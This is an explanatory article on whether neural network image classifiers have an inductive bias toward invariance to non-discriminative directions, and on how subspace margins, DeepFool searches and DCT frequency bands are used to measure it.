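# Inductive bias toward invariance in neural networks and how to measure it

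## Decision boundaries, invariance and inductive bias

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers (the weights) that a training procedure sets using labelled examples. A faint change to the pixels can switch a trained network's label, while a much stronger change of another kind can leave it the same. A network is invariant to a change if its output stays the same, or nearly so. Inductive bias is a learning algorithm's tendency to reach some of the solutions that fit its training data rather than others. In 2020, a group at two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zürich, claimed that neural networks have an inductive bias toward invariance. According to this claim, when responding to a change would not help a network fit the training examples,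 training tends to produce a network that does not respond to it.

### Scores, boundaries and directions

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, 3,072 in all, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. From this point x the network computes one score for each label, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. (Researchers call the scores logits. A further step usually converts them to probabilities, which does not change their order.)

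The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one label to another. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) defines the boundary between labels k and l as the set of x for which fₖ(x) − fₗ(x) = 0. The prediction switches there only if no third label has a higher score. The boundary divides the input space into regions that each have one label. Nobody can write a formula for its shape in a network of practical size, so researchers explore it by starting at an image and moving through input space.

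The direction of a move in input space is how much each pixel value changes relative to the others. Raising every value by the same amount is one direction, which brightens the whole picture. Raising the left half while lowering the right half is another. The subspace spanned by a set of directions contains every move that combines them, so the subspace spanned by these two also contains the move that brightens only the left half. The length of a move is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

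Most of the experiments use one of three image datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and ships. ImageNet is a far larger database of photographs, usually resized to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives the network 150,528 input numbers at three colour values per pixel. The classifiers are mostly convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image.

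### An example with two pixels

Suppose that a picture has only two values, x₁ and x₂, so that it is a point on a sheet of paper. Every training point with the label "plus" has x₁ = 1 and every point with the label "minus" has x₁ = −1. The second value is noise, spread between −3 and 3 in the same way for both labels. (This is a cut-down version of a synthetic dataset in *Hold me tight!*, which has one informative coordinate and 99 noisy ones.)

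A discriminative direction is an input direction along which the training data carry information about the label. Here the horizontal direction is discriminative, and the vertical direction is non-discriminative because knowing x₂ does not help predict the label. A slanted direction mixes the two and carries some information. Even a pattern that no person would notice is discriminative if it is associated with the label in the training data.

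Three different classifiers can label every training point correctly. Each predicts "plus" when its score is above zero. The first has the score x₁, and its boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0. The second has the score x₁ + 0.3·x₂, and its boundary is a tilted line. The third has the score x₁ + 0.9·sin(5x₂), and its boundary is wavy. All three fit the training data because x₁ is 1 or −1 at every training point, and the added term is always smaller in magnitude.

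Only the classifier with the upright boundary is invariant to the vertical direction. The training point (1, −3) is a distance of 1 from that boundary, and moving it vertically never brings it any closer. The same point is less than 0.1 from the tilted boundary, and moving it down by a third of a unit flips its label.

Moving a training point vertically never changes the label the wavy classifier gives it, but the score of a "plus" point varies between 0.1 and 1.9, and the boundary comes within 0.1 of some points. The classifier labels all new points from the same source correctly, because they also have x₁ equal to 1 or −1. Perfect accuracy on new data therefore does not show how far away the boundary is or whether the scores depend on a direction that carries no information.

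### Choosing one solution among many

The training data do not favour the upright line over the other two boundaries, yet a learning algorithm returns a single function. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Mitchell (1980) defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the training examples. He called the generalizations consistent with those examples the version space, and argued that consistency alone can never select one of them. According to *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020), the term "inductive bias" distinguishes this sense from other kinds of bias.

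In early work, the bias could be a hard limit. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, pointed out that a program that describes concepts in a fixed language may be unable to learn a concept that its language cannot describe. Neural networks rarely have this limit. They can in principle represent functions of any complexity, including all three boundaries above, so the bias that matters for them is a preference among functions they could represent. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023), following a 2018 definition by Battaglia and colleagues, describes bias this way, as something that ranks one solution above another independently of the observed data. One of its examples is the ℓ₁ penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and generally promotes solutions with many zero weights.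 On the two-pixel data, this penalty favours the upright line, whose weight on x₂ is zero, over the tilted one.

Not every inductive bias is a good one. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out that the version space contains at least one generalization that gets every new data point wrong, so an algorithm that preferred it would be no better than one that refuses to answer. Mitchell's argument shows that a learner needs some bias, but not which bias it needs.

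*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) attributes a network's inductive bias to the architecture, the training algorithm and manipulations of the training data. The last source is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires the bias to be independent of the observed data. This difficulty matters for invariance because the training set determines which directions are discriminative, but not how a classifier responds to the other directions.

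A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training point, also fits the two-pixel training set perfectly. But its predictions depend on the vertical direction, even though that direction is pure noise. For example, if the highest "plus" point has x₂ = 2 and the highest "minus" point has x₂ = 3, an input that moves straight up from that "plus" point changes label once x₂ passes 4.5, because the "minus" point is then closer. If a neural network's predictions don't depend on the vertical direction, the explanation has to include something about the network or its training as well as the data.

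### Directions are not transformations

Much of the computer vision literature instead calls a classifier invariant if it gives the same answer when a picture is rotated, shifted or rescaled. A direction is the same list of pixel changes for every picture, whereas the changes a transformation makes depend on the picture. For example, shifting a white square on a black background one pixel to the right turns a column of pixels white at the square's right edge and a column black at its left edge, but shifting an entirely black picture changes nothing. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on adversarial robustness, writes the change as r(x) = T(x) − x, where T is the transformation and x is the original picture.

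Neither kind of invariance implies the other. A classifier that uses only the average brightness of a square picture gives the same score after a quarter turn, because the turn just rearranges the pixels, but its score changes if any single pixel changes. The upright classifier in the two-pixel example is invariant to x₂, but swapping the two values would make it fail.

To make a network invariant to transformations, engineers usually add transformed copies of the training images, a practice called data augmentation, and hope that the network learns to give them all the same label. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, warns that training with random rotations of up to 10 degrees may not be sufficient for larger rotations. In data augmentation, a person decides in advance what the network should disregard, whereas the claim about inductive bias concerns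 directions that nobody singled out.

### The puzzle of the nearby boundary

Like the upright line, a good classifier should ignore changes to the input that carry no information about the label. Adversarial perturbations seem to show that neural networks behave very differently.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, found by optimisation, that changes the predicted label. A common method is to search for the shortest r such that x + r has a different label from x. The length of r is the distance from x to the decision boundary. Restricting the search to a chosen subspace gives the subspace margin, the main measure in the later experiments. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report in their review that, for almost any picture a standard network labels correctly, such a search finds a perturbation that people can hardly see. Random noise has to be very strong to fool the same network.

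Neural networks remain vulnerable to adversarial examples after more than a decade of work on the problem. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a standard convolutional network labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. A 2023 network built to resist such attacks still labels 71.07% correctly under attack, though this is an upper bound because a stronger attack may exist. Salvatore et al. consider networks still far less robust than human vision.

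The boundary lies close to a picture in many directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test pictures and searched for the shortest perturbation of each that reached the boundary, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction, and for a normally trained network the perturbations became visible only beyond about the fiftieth. Random mixtures of the directions mostly met the boundary at similar distances, but this result covers only mixtures that reached it before any pixel left its permitted range, at least 40% of them for the normally trained network. The boundary may be further away for the rest.

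These findings are compatible with a bias toward invariance, although they seem to contradict it. Fifty directions are fewer than 2% of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture. If the upright classifier is extended to 3,072 dimensions, with x₁ still its score and every other coordinate noise, it is exactly invariant to 3,071 orthogonal directions, and every picture can still lie close to the boundary along the remaining one. A random direction has a component of only about 1/√3,072 along x₁, so a random move has to be roughly 55 times as long as the shortest one before the label flips. For an ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 dimensions, the factor is nearly 390. A classifier that is invariant to almost all directions can therefore resist random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

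The decision boundary is close in certain directions that look like meaningless noise to people. One possible explanation is that these directions are discriminative, meaning they help tell classes apart. The review describes a 2019 experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues computed adversarial perturbations for a set of ImageNet pictures, gave each altered picture the wrong label that the perturbation had produced, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked false to people, yet the new network had non-trivial accuracy on unaltered test pictures. This could happen only if the perturbations contained patterns that go with the labels.

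A rival explanation emphasizes input dimension. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that the smallest distortion an attacker needs for a fixed success rate shrinks systematically as image resolution rises, in both standard and robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric reason. They sampled inputs that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence, and found that these inputs spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural pictures of a class. They argue that a region extending in nearly every dimension comes close to any picture. However, their figure counts the dimensions over which the samples spread, not how much of the space the region fills. Both explanations may be partly true, and the overall distance to the boundary cannot distinguish them because it does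 not show which directions the network uses.

### Where the phrase comes from

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use the phrase "inductive bias of deep learning towards invariance" in their 2020 review (revised in 2021). They describe invariance as a network's tendency to ignore non-discriminative features of the training data and so assign the same label to large regions of the input space. They call this "a generally expected property of any learning algorithm" and note that adversarial examples are evidence against it, but say that recent work has confirmed it for deep networks.

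That recent work is *Hold me tight!*, in which the same four people describe a "strong inductive bias of the networks towards invariance to non-discriminative features". Modas, one of the four, repeats the claim in nearly the same words in his thesis. The confirmation came from the group that coined the phrase, so independent measurements are stronger evidence than the number of texts that contain it.

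The phrase "expected of any learning algorithm" is also ambiguous. It could mean that every algorithm is invariant to non-discriminative directions, which the nearest-neighbour classifier shows is false, or that every algorithm should be, which is reasonable. A footnote in *Hold me tight!* leans toward the second reading, calling invariance "a desired property for any classification method". The review also cites theoretical work that identifies the ability to tell informative subspaces from uninformative ones as a main advantage of deep networks over kernel methods, an older family of algorithms that compare new inputs with the training examples. If algorithms differ in this ability, invariance is a matter of degree, and one has to measure it for each combination of data, architecture and training.

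## Measuring the distance to the decision boundary within a subspace

One can test whether a classifier ignores a direction by moving an input along it and measuring the distance to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. The longer this distance, the less the label depends on that direction. For a subspace of many directions, one has to search for the shortest move within the subspace that changes the label.

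### The subspace margin

Let F(x) be the label that a classifier gives to the input x, and let V be a subspace of the input space. The subspace margin of x in V is the length of the shortest perturbation δ in V for which F(x + δ) ≠ F(x). Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) defined this quantity in *Robustness of classifiers* to compare random noise with adversarial perturbations, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues based their 2020 experiments on it.

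If V is the whole input space, the subspace margin is the ordinary distance to the decision boundary, or full margin. The subspace margin is never smaller than the full margin, because the unrestricted search also includes every perturbation in V. If no perturbation in V changes the label, the margin is infinite. Each margin describes a single input, so researchers measure many inputs and report the median and the spread.

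An infinite margin means that the label is invariant, but the score may still change. For example, the wavy two-pixel classifier has the score x₁ + 0.9·sin(5x₂), so moving a training point vertically changes its score but not its label.

For a linear classifier with two labels, the margin has an exact formula. Suppose that the score is w·x, where w is a list of weights, and that the sign of the score decides the label. A perturbation δ reaches the boundary when w·δ = −w·x. Now split w into the part that lies in V, written Pw (the projection of w onto V), and a remainder at right angles to V. Since δ lies in V, the remainder adds nothing to w·δ, so w·δ = Pw·δ. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so |w·x| ≤ ‖Pw‖·‖δ‖, where ‖·‖ means length. A perturbation parallel to Pw turns this inequality into an equality, and therefore:

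subspace margin = |w·x| / ‖Pw‖

If the score also has a constant term b, the numerator is |w·x + b|.

A linear classifier with weights w = (3, 0.4, 0) gives the input x = (1, 1, 1) a score of w·x = 3.4. Along the first axis, the projection of w has length 3, so the margin is 3.4/3 = 1.13. Along the second, it has length 0.4, so the margin is 3.4/0.4 = 8.5 (lowering x₂ from 1 to −7.5 brings the score to 3 − 3 = 0). Along the third, the projection is zero, so the margin is infinite. The full margin is 3.4/3.03 = 1.12, but we can't tell from it which axes the classifier uses.

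Only the numerator of the formula depends on the input, so the ratio between a linear classifier's margins in two subspaces is the same for every input. Comparing this ratio across inputs makes it easy to tell a flat boundary from a curved one.

### DeepFool and its constrained form

A neural network has no single w, but close to any input its scores are approximately linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used this fact to search for short adversarial perturbations. With two labels, their algorithm works as follows:

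1. At the current point, compute the score f and its gradient g, the list of rates at which the score changes with each input value.
2. Treat the score as linear with weights g, and take the shortest step that would bring this linear score to zero, which is −(f/‖g‖²)·g.
3. If the label has not changed, repeat both operations from the new point.
4. Once the label has changed, add up all the steps. Since the search often converges to a point exactly on the boundary, lengthen the total by 2% to reach the other side.

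With more than two labels, each step of the algorithm estimates the distance to the boundary between the predicted label and every other label. Each estimate is the difference between the two labels' scores divided by the length of the difference between those scores' gradients. The algorithm then steps toward the boundary with the smallest estimated distance. With two labels, the procedure is a version of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

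Subspace-constrained DeepFool replaces each gradient, or difference of gradients, with its projection onto V, both when estimating distances and when taking the step. Every step therefore lies in V, as does their sum. For a linear classifier with two labels, a single step gives exactly the margin in the formula above. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used a method of this kind and, where they needed more precision, refined the length of the perturbation with a binary search along the direction it had found.

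On the wavy classifier, the search starts at the point (1, 0), where the score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 4.5). The first step leads to about (0.95, −0.21), where the linear approximation of the score is zero but the true score is 0.17, because the sine wave bends. Three more steps bring the point to the boundary near (0.90, −0.30), a distance of 0.31 from the start. The nearest boundary point is slightly closer, at a distance of 0.29, near (0.84, −0.24).

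If V contains only the horizontal direction, the constrained search reaches the boundary in one step and finds the correct margin of 1. If V contains only the vertical direction, there is no boundary in V and the search would never end. A program therefore needs a limit on the number of steps and a rule for recording inputs that reach that limit.

### Why not a fixed-size attack, and why no pixel limits

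Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack in robustness research, limits the perturbation to a fixed length ε. It repeatedly adjusts the perturbation to raise the loss, the error measure that training reduces, and shortens the perturbation whenever it exceeds ε. A successful attack shows that the boundary lies within ε of the input, but it doesn't give the exact distance. In their review, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues treat minimal and ε-constrained perturbations as solutions to two different optimisation problems. The subspace margin is defined by a minimal perturbation.

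One could still estimate a distance with PGD by repeating the attack at many values of ε for every input and subspace. In the synthetic experiment described below, one network's median margin is 2.5 in one subspace and 102 in another, so a single value such as ε = 10 would change almost every label in the first and almost none in the second. The step size would also need adjusting, since in a small subspace the usual steps may be too short for the perturbation to reach length ε.

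Attacks on image classifiers usually also keep each pixel within its permitted range, such as 0 to 1. According to the review by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, this limit is mostly a security requirement, because pixel values outside the range would reveal an attack. They dropped the limit in the margin experiments because they wanted to measure the distance to the boundary rather than produce a plausible picture.

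If pixel values were limited to the range 0 to 1, the margin would depend on the picture's own pixel values as well as on the classifier. A pixel already at 1 cannot get any brighter, so some pictures could not be changed in some directions. No perturbation of a CIFAR-10 picture could be longer than √3,072, or about 55, however invariant the network was. Without the limit, though, long perturbations produce inputs that are not pictures, and a large margin partly describes how the network classifies inputs it will never receive.

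### Random subspaces hide the contrast

The choice of subspace matters as much as the choice of search. Suppose a researcher doesn't know which directions are discriminative and picks an S-dimensional subspace of the D-dimensional input space at random. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, the margin within that subspace depends on the length of w's projection onto it.

If we draw D perpendicular axes at random, the squared components of w along them add up to ‖w‖². Each axis is equally likely to point in any direction, so each squared component is ‖w‖²/D on average, and those along the S axes that span the subspace add up to ‖w‖²·S/D on average. The projection Pw therefore has a length of about ‖w‖·√(S/D). Dividing |w·x| by this length gives a subspace margin of about √(D/S) times the full margin.

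*Hold me tight!* inverts the factor, printing it as √(S/D). This must be a slip, because √(S/D) is less than 1 for any proper subspace, and a restricted search cannot find a shorter perturbation than an unrestricted one. The theorem in Fawzi and colleagues has √(D/S). By this rule, the margin in a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions is only ten times the margin in the full space. A 2019 attack on ImageNet networks is consistent with this. It changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of roughly 150,000 and still succeeded more than 98.6% of the time. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) cites this attack as a motivation.

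The rule is much less precise in small subspaces. With two labels and a subspace of at least 250 dimensions, the theorem guarantees with at least 70% probability that the margin is within about 15% of the value the rule gives. For a three-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space, the rule gives a factor of 5.8, but the theorem guarantees only that the factor is between about 2.6 and 26, with the same probability.

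Fawzi and colleagues also prove a version for curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small. The permitted curvature shrinks in proportion to S/D, because the boundary is further away within a small subspace. For a three-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space, the boundary would have to be about as flat as a sphere whose radius is over 3,000 times the full margin. In their experiments, the estimates were accurate for the image classifiers of 2016, but the theorem does not guarantee this for every deep network.

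Because of this scaling, margins can fail to reveal invariance when they are measured along the wrong axes. For example, if a linear classifier in 100 dimensions uses only the first coordinate, an input at distance 1 from its boundary has a margin of 1 along that coordinate axis and infinite margins along the other 99. Along 100 random perpendicular axes, each margin is typically around 10, because every axis has a small component along the first coordinate. The strong contrast between directions disappears, even though the classifier is the same.

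Similar margins in every subspace can mean that the network uses all directions, or that the chosen subspaces are not aligned with the directions it uses. For photographs, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues chose frequency bands as their subspaces because these seemed well aligned with the features of the datasets. With synthetic data, the experimenter does not have to guess, because they decide which direction carries the label.

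### One useful direction among a hundred

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues generated 10,000 training points in 100 dimensions, each with a label y of +1 or −1. The first coordinate was ε·y with ε = 5, and the other 99 were independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. They then applied a random rotation to the whole dataset so that a network biased toward the original axes would gain no advantage. The rotation turned the first coordinate into a slanted direction, u₁, which is the only one that separates the two labels.

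Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden layers of 500 neurons each, which has about 2.3 million weights, far more than the number of training points. According to their supplement, they used stochastic gradient descent (small weight changes, each computed from a few examples) for 500 passes through the data, with no explicit penalty on the weights. The network labelled every test point correctly. As a baseline, they repeated the experiment with logistic regression, a linear classifier with one weight per input coordinate.

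They measured both classifiers' margins on 1,000 points in four subspaces: u₁, its orthogonal complement (the 99-dimensional space at right angles to u₁), a random three-dimensional subspace of that complement, and a random three-dimensional subspace of the whole space. The table gives the median margins, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Subspace | Dimensions | Ten-layer network | Logistic regression |
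|---|---|---|---|
| Useful direction u₁ | 1 | 2.50 (1.74 to 3.22) | 2.49 (2.39 to 2.60) |
| Orthogonal complement of u₁ | 99 | 12.36 (4.85 to 31.60) | 38.3 (36.7 to 39.92) |
| Random, inside the complement | 3 | 102.0 (30.68 to 229.5) | 192.98 (184.95 to 201.16) |
| Random, in the whole space | 3 | 27.90 (17.21 to 80.61) | 12.08 (11.57 to 12.59) |

The network's boundary is clearly closest along u₁. The comparison with the complement understates the contrast, because a search that can combine 99 directions has far more freedom than a search along a single line. In the three-dimensional subspace inside the complement, the median margin is 41 times the one along u₁. A noise vector in this dataset has a typical length of √99, or about 10, so a perturbation of length 102 moves the input far outside the region covered by the training data.

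The network's median margin is 102 in the random subspace confined to the complement and 27.9 in the random subspace of the whole space, although both have the same number of dimensions. Only the latter contains a small component of u₁, which is enough to bring the boundary much closer. Measuring only random subspaces of the whole space would therefore have missed the network's most stable directions.

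The median of 2.50 along u₁ is puzzling because, if the two classes lie at +5 and −5, a boundary halfway between them is 5 away from each. The text of *Hold me tight!* gives the median margin as ε/2, which agrees with the table but not with the construction as printed.

The discrepancy probably arises because the classes in the actual experiment were at ±2.5, with ε as the gap between them. The ratio between the regression's margins in the complement and along u₁ implies that the vector of its noise weights is 0.065 times as long as its weight on u₁. With noise of standard deviation 1, the margins along u₁ should then have a standard deviation of 0.065 across points, so that 90% of them fall within about 0.11 of the median. The measured range of 2.39 to 2.60 fits this almost exactly. If the classes had been at ±5 and a later error had halved all the margins, the range would be half as wide.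 The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between the network and the regression, because both have nearly the same margin along u₁.

### The linear baseline is more invariant

A simple measure of invariance is the median margin in the complement divided by the median margin along u₁. This ratio is about 4.9 for the ten-layer network and 15.4 for the logistic regression, so the network is less invariant. In the complement, 95% of the network's margins are at most 31.60 and 95% of the regression's are at least 36.7, so the distributions do not overlap between the listed percentiles.

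Search errors cannot explain the difference. The regression's margins are exact because its boundary is flat, so DeepFool reaches it in one step. DeepFool may overestimate the network's margins, but correcting them would make the network look even less invariant.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the network is "approximately invariant" in the complement. They use the regression only to argue that finite and fluctuating margins there do not prove that the network has learned a complicated boundary, since a linear classifier would show similar effects. The regression supports their point about finite margins, because its own margins are also far from infinite.

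It does not support them on fluctuations. In all four subspaces, the regression's 95th percentile margin is about 9% above its 5th, as expected when only the numerator |w·x| varies from input to input. The network's margins vary by a factor of 6.5 between the same percentiles in the complement, but by a factor of only 1.9 along u₁. If the boundary were flat, they would vary by the same factor in every subspace, so it must be curved, unless the search missed much closer crossings for some of the points.

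This result weakens the claim about inductive bias if the claim means that deep networks are especially good at becoming invariant to useless directions, because a regression with 100 weights did three times better than a network with millions. Depth may even have reduced the invariance, but comparing one network with one regression can't establish that. Testing it would require training networks of several depths on the same data, each from several random starting points.

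A more modest interpretation still holds. The network could have represented boundaries that twist between the training points in any of the 99 noise directions, but training produced one that is usually further from a point than the length of a typical noise vector.

The regression's flat boundary could have tilted toward the noise directions, so linearity alone doesn't explain its invariance. The largest of 10,000 Gaussian draws is usually a little below 4, so with the classes at ±2.5, a linear classifier could have a noise weight vector about 0.65 times as long as its weight on u₁ and still label every training point correctly. Its ratio would be only about 1.5, whereas the regression reached 15.4, so training also produced an unusually invariant solution among those that fit.

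### Why the margins stay finite

Neither model has an infinite margin in the complement, even though noise unrelated to the label should not influence a classifier. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain why in their supplement, using a linear classifier that can be solved by hand. Its weights start at zero, and one gradient step to raise y·(w·x) on every training point makes them equal to the sum of y·x over the N training points.

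Along u₁, each point contributes y·(ε·y) = ε, since y² = 1, so the total is Nε. Along a noise direction, each point contributes its label times a zero-mean Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. Multiplying by a label of ±1 leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the contributions partly cancel and their sum has standard deviation σ√N. The useful weight therefore grows as N and the noise weight as √N, so the noise weight shrinks relative to the useful weight but is almost never exactly zero.

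For an S-dimensional subspace of the complement, one adds up S squared noise weights. Let ξ be the margin along u₁ divided by the margin in that subspace. By the margin formula, ξ is the length of the noise weights in the subspace divided by the weight on u₁, which gives the last line of the proof:

ξ² ~ (σ²/(Nε²)) · χ²(S)

Here χ²(S) is the chi-squared distribution, which describes the sum of S squared standard Gaussian numbers. Its mean is S, so the margin in the subspace is about (ε/σ)·√(N/S) times the margin along u₁. Doubling this ratio takes four times as many training points, and it becomes infinite only with infinite data.

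The proposition at the start of the proof misprints this expression as Nσ²·χ²(S). If that version were correct, more training data would make the classifier less invariant, and with 10,000 points the boundary would be about a thousand times closer in the complement than along u₁.

With N = 10,000, S = 99 and the classes at ±2.5, the correct formula predicts a margin in the complement about 25 times the margin along u₁. With the classes at ±5, as printed, the ratio would be about 50. The regression gave a lower ratio, 15.4. It ran for more than one step, and logistic regression gives more weight to the points nearest the boundary, so the noise averages out over fewer than 10,000 points. This may explain the lower ratio.

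The proof also makes it less clear what counts as a non-discriminative direction. The noise is unrelated to the label in the process that generated the data, but in any particular set of 10,000 points, each noise direction has a small accidental correlation with the label, and a learning algorithm is trained only on those points. A finite margin along a noise direction can therefore reflect a correlation that is present in the training set. The argument covers only a linear classifier after one step, and it cannot explain the gap between the network and the regression, because both were trained on the same kind of data.

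The chi-squared variation also differs from the spread in the table, because it describes how ξ would change from one training set to another. For a given linear classifier and subspace, ξ is the same at every input, so the proof doesn't explain the network's wide spread across test points.

### How the search can fail

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe DeepFool as a greedy algorithm that may not find the shortest label-changing perturbation. Any label-changing perturbation is at least as long as the true margin, so every margin measured by such a search on a neural network is an upper bound.

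A weak search overestimates the distance to the boundary, which makes a network look more invariant than it is. A small measured margin is still solid evidence that the boundary is close, because anyone can apply the perturbation and watch the label change. But a large margin could mean either that the boundary is far away or that the search missed a closer point on it.

The comparisons in the 2015 paper indicate how large the error can be. On a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, DeepFool needed perturbations averaging 3.0% of the picture's length. A slower optimisation method needed 3.9%, and the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, needed 13%. The network would have seemed more than four times as robust if judged by the single-step attack alone. Newer attacks find shorter perturbations than DeepFool, so margins from 2020 may also be somewhat too long.

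The search is also least reliable when the margin is large. The length of each step is |f| divided by the length of the projected gradient. In a subspace that hardly affects the network's output, the projected gradient is tiny, so the step is very long, but the linear approximation holds only near the starting point. On the wavy classifier, the point (1, 0.3) has a score of 1.9 and a vertical gradient of 0.32. A search restricted to the vertical direction would start with a step of about 6 units, crossing almost five waves. No boundary lies on that path, but if one did, the search would probably have jumped over it.

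In the extreme case, the subspace is at right angles to the score's gradient at x, so the projected gradient is zero. Dohmatob and colleagues point out that if the score is also convex (curves only upward), no perturbation in the subspace brings x any closer to the boundary. But neural network scores are generally not convex. They can be flat around an input and change sharply further out, which a search that relies on the local gradient cannot detect.

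The binary search that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues sometimes added shortens a perturbation that overshoots the boundary, but it searches only along the direction that DeepFool has already found. If a line in that direction crosses the boundary several times, the search may also return a crossing that isn't the nearest.

For a single direction such as u₁, one can avoid most of these difficulties by testing many points along the line in both directions and noting where the label first changes. This check can miss only regions narrower than the spacing between the points. An exhaustive scan is impossible in 99 dimensions, but one can run different attacks from several random starting points in the subspace and keep the shortest perturbation that any of them finds.

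## Frequency bands as measuring subspaces

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured subspace margins on photographs using frequency bands as the subspaces. These bands group image patterns by how fine they are. A low-frequency band contains broad gradients of light and shade, while a high-frequency band contains stripes and checks only a pixel or two wide.

### The discrete cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a picture as a sum of fixed wave patterns. A greyscale picture of two by two pixels needs four patterns: one is uniform, one has a bright left half and a dark right half, one has a bright top and a dark bottom, and one is a checkerboard. If the values in each pattern are ½ or −½, every pattern has length 1 and is at right angles to the others.

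Suppose the picture has the values 8 and 6 in its top row and 4 and 2 in its bottom row. A pattern's coefficient measures how much of that pattern the picture contains. It is calculated by multiplying each pixel by the pattern's value at that position and adding up the results. The coefficients here are 10, 2, 4 and 0, and adding the patterns, each multiplied by its coefficient, gives back the picture. The squared coefficients add up to 120, and so do the squared pixel values, because the DCT only rotates the axes of the input space. A perturbation therefore has the same length in pixels and in DCT coefficients.

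A picture of N by N pixels has N² patterns. Each has a vertical index i and a horizontal index j, both running from 0 to N − 1. At the pixel in row m and column n, counting from 0, the value of pattern (i, j) is proportional to

cos(π(2m + 1)i / 2N) · cos(π(2n + 1)j / 2N)

The index i is the number of half-waves from top to bottom, and j is the number from left to right. Pattern (0, 0) is uniform, pattern (1, 0) fades from bright at the top to dark at the bottom, and pattern (N − 1, N − 1) resembles a checkerboard. Arranged in a square grid with (0, 0) at the top left, the patterns become finer toward the bottom right.

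### Blocks along the diagonal

A block of K by K cells in this grid selects K² patterns of similar fineness. The subspace they span contains every perturbation that combines those patterns and no others. In a colour picture each pattern can appear separately in red, green and blue, so the subspace has 3K² dimensions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues slid such a block down the diagonal of the grid in steps of T cells and measured the margin at every stop. (Their printed formula lists only the K patterns on the diagonal itself, but their text describes full blocks.)

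The CIFAR-10 experiments use K = 8 and T = 2, which gives 13 subspaces of 192 dimensions, each about 6% of the input space. The ImageNet experiments use K = 16 and T = 16, which gives 14 subspaces of 768 dimensions, each about 0.5% of the input space. Within a dataset, all the subspaces have the same number of dimensions, so a difference in margin can't come from searching over more dimensions. Neighbouring blocks share 49 of their 64 patterns on MNIST, where K = 8 and T = 1, and 36 of 64 on CIFAR-10. The curves for these two datasets would therefore look fairly smooth even if the network's sensitivity changed abruptly from one frequency to the next.

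The diagonal leaves out patterns that are fine in one direction and coarse in the other, such as thin vertical stripes. On ImageNet, the 14 blocks cover only a fourteenth of the grid. To check whether these omissions mattered, the group also measured margins in blocks spread over the whole grid, using 500 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 for ImageNet. They found similar trends from low to high frequencies.

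### The margin curves of 2020

All the networks in these experiments were convolutional. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained LeNet and ResNet-18 on MNIST, with test accuracies of 99.35% and 99.53%. On CIFAR-10 they trained VGG-19, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which reached between 89.39% and 93.03%. For ImageNet they downloaded pretrained versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, with accuracies between 71.59% and 76.15%. They measured the diagonal margins of 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 500 from ImageNet.

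On MNIST and ImageNet, the median margin is small at low frequencies and large at high frequencies, while on CIFAR-10 it is nearly the same at all frequencies. The group concluded that the MNIST and ImageNet networks mainly use low-frequency features, and that the CIFAR-10 networks use features at all frequencies.

Different networks trained on the same dataset gave similar curves, so the choice among these architectures mattered less than the data. Architecture may matter more in a wider comparison. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, 2023) used gradients rather than margins and found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, architecture and training method.

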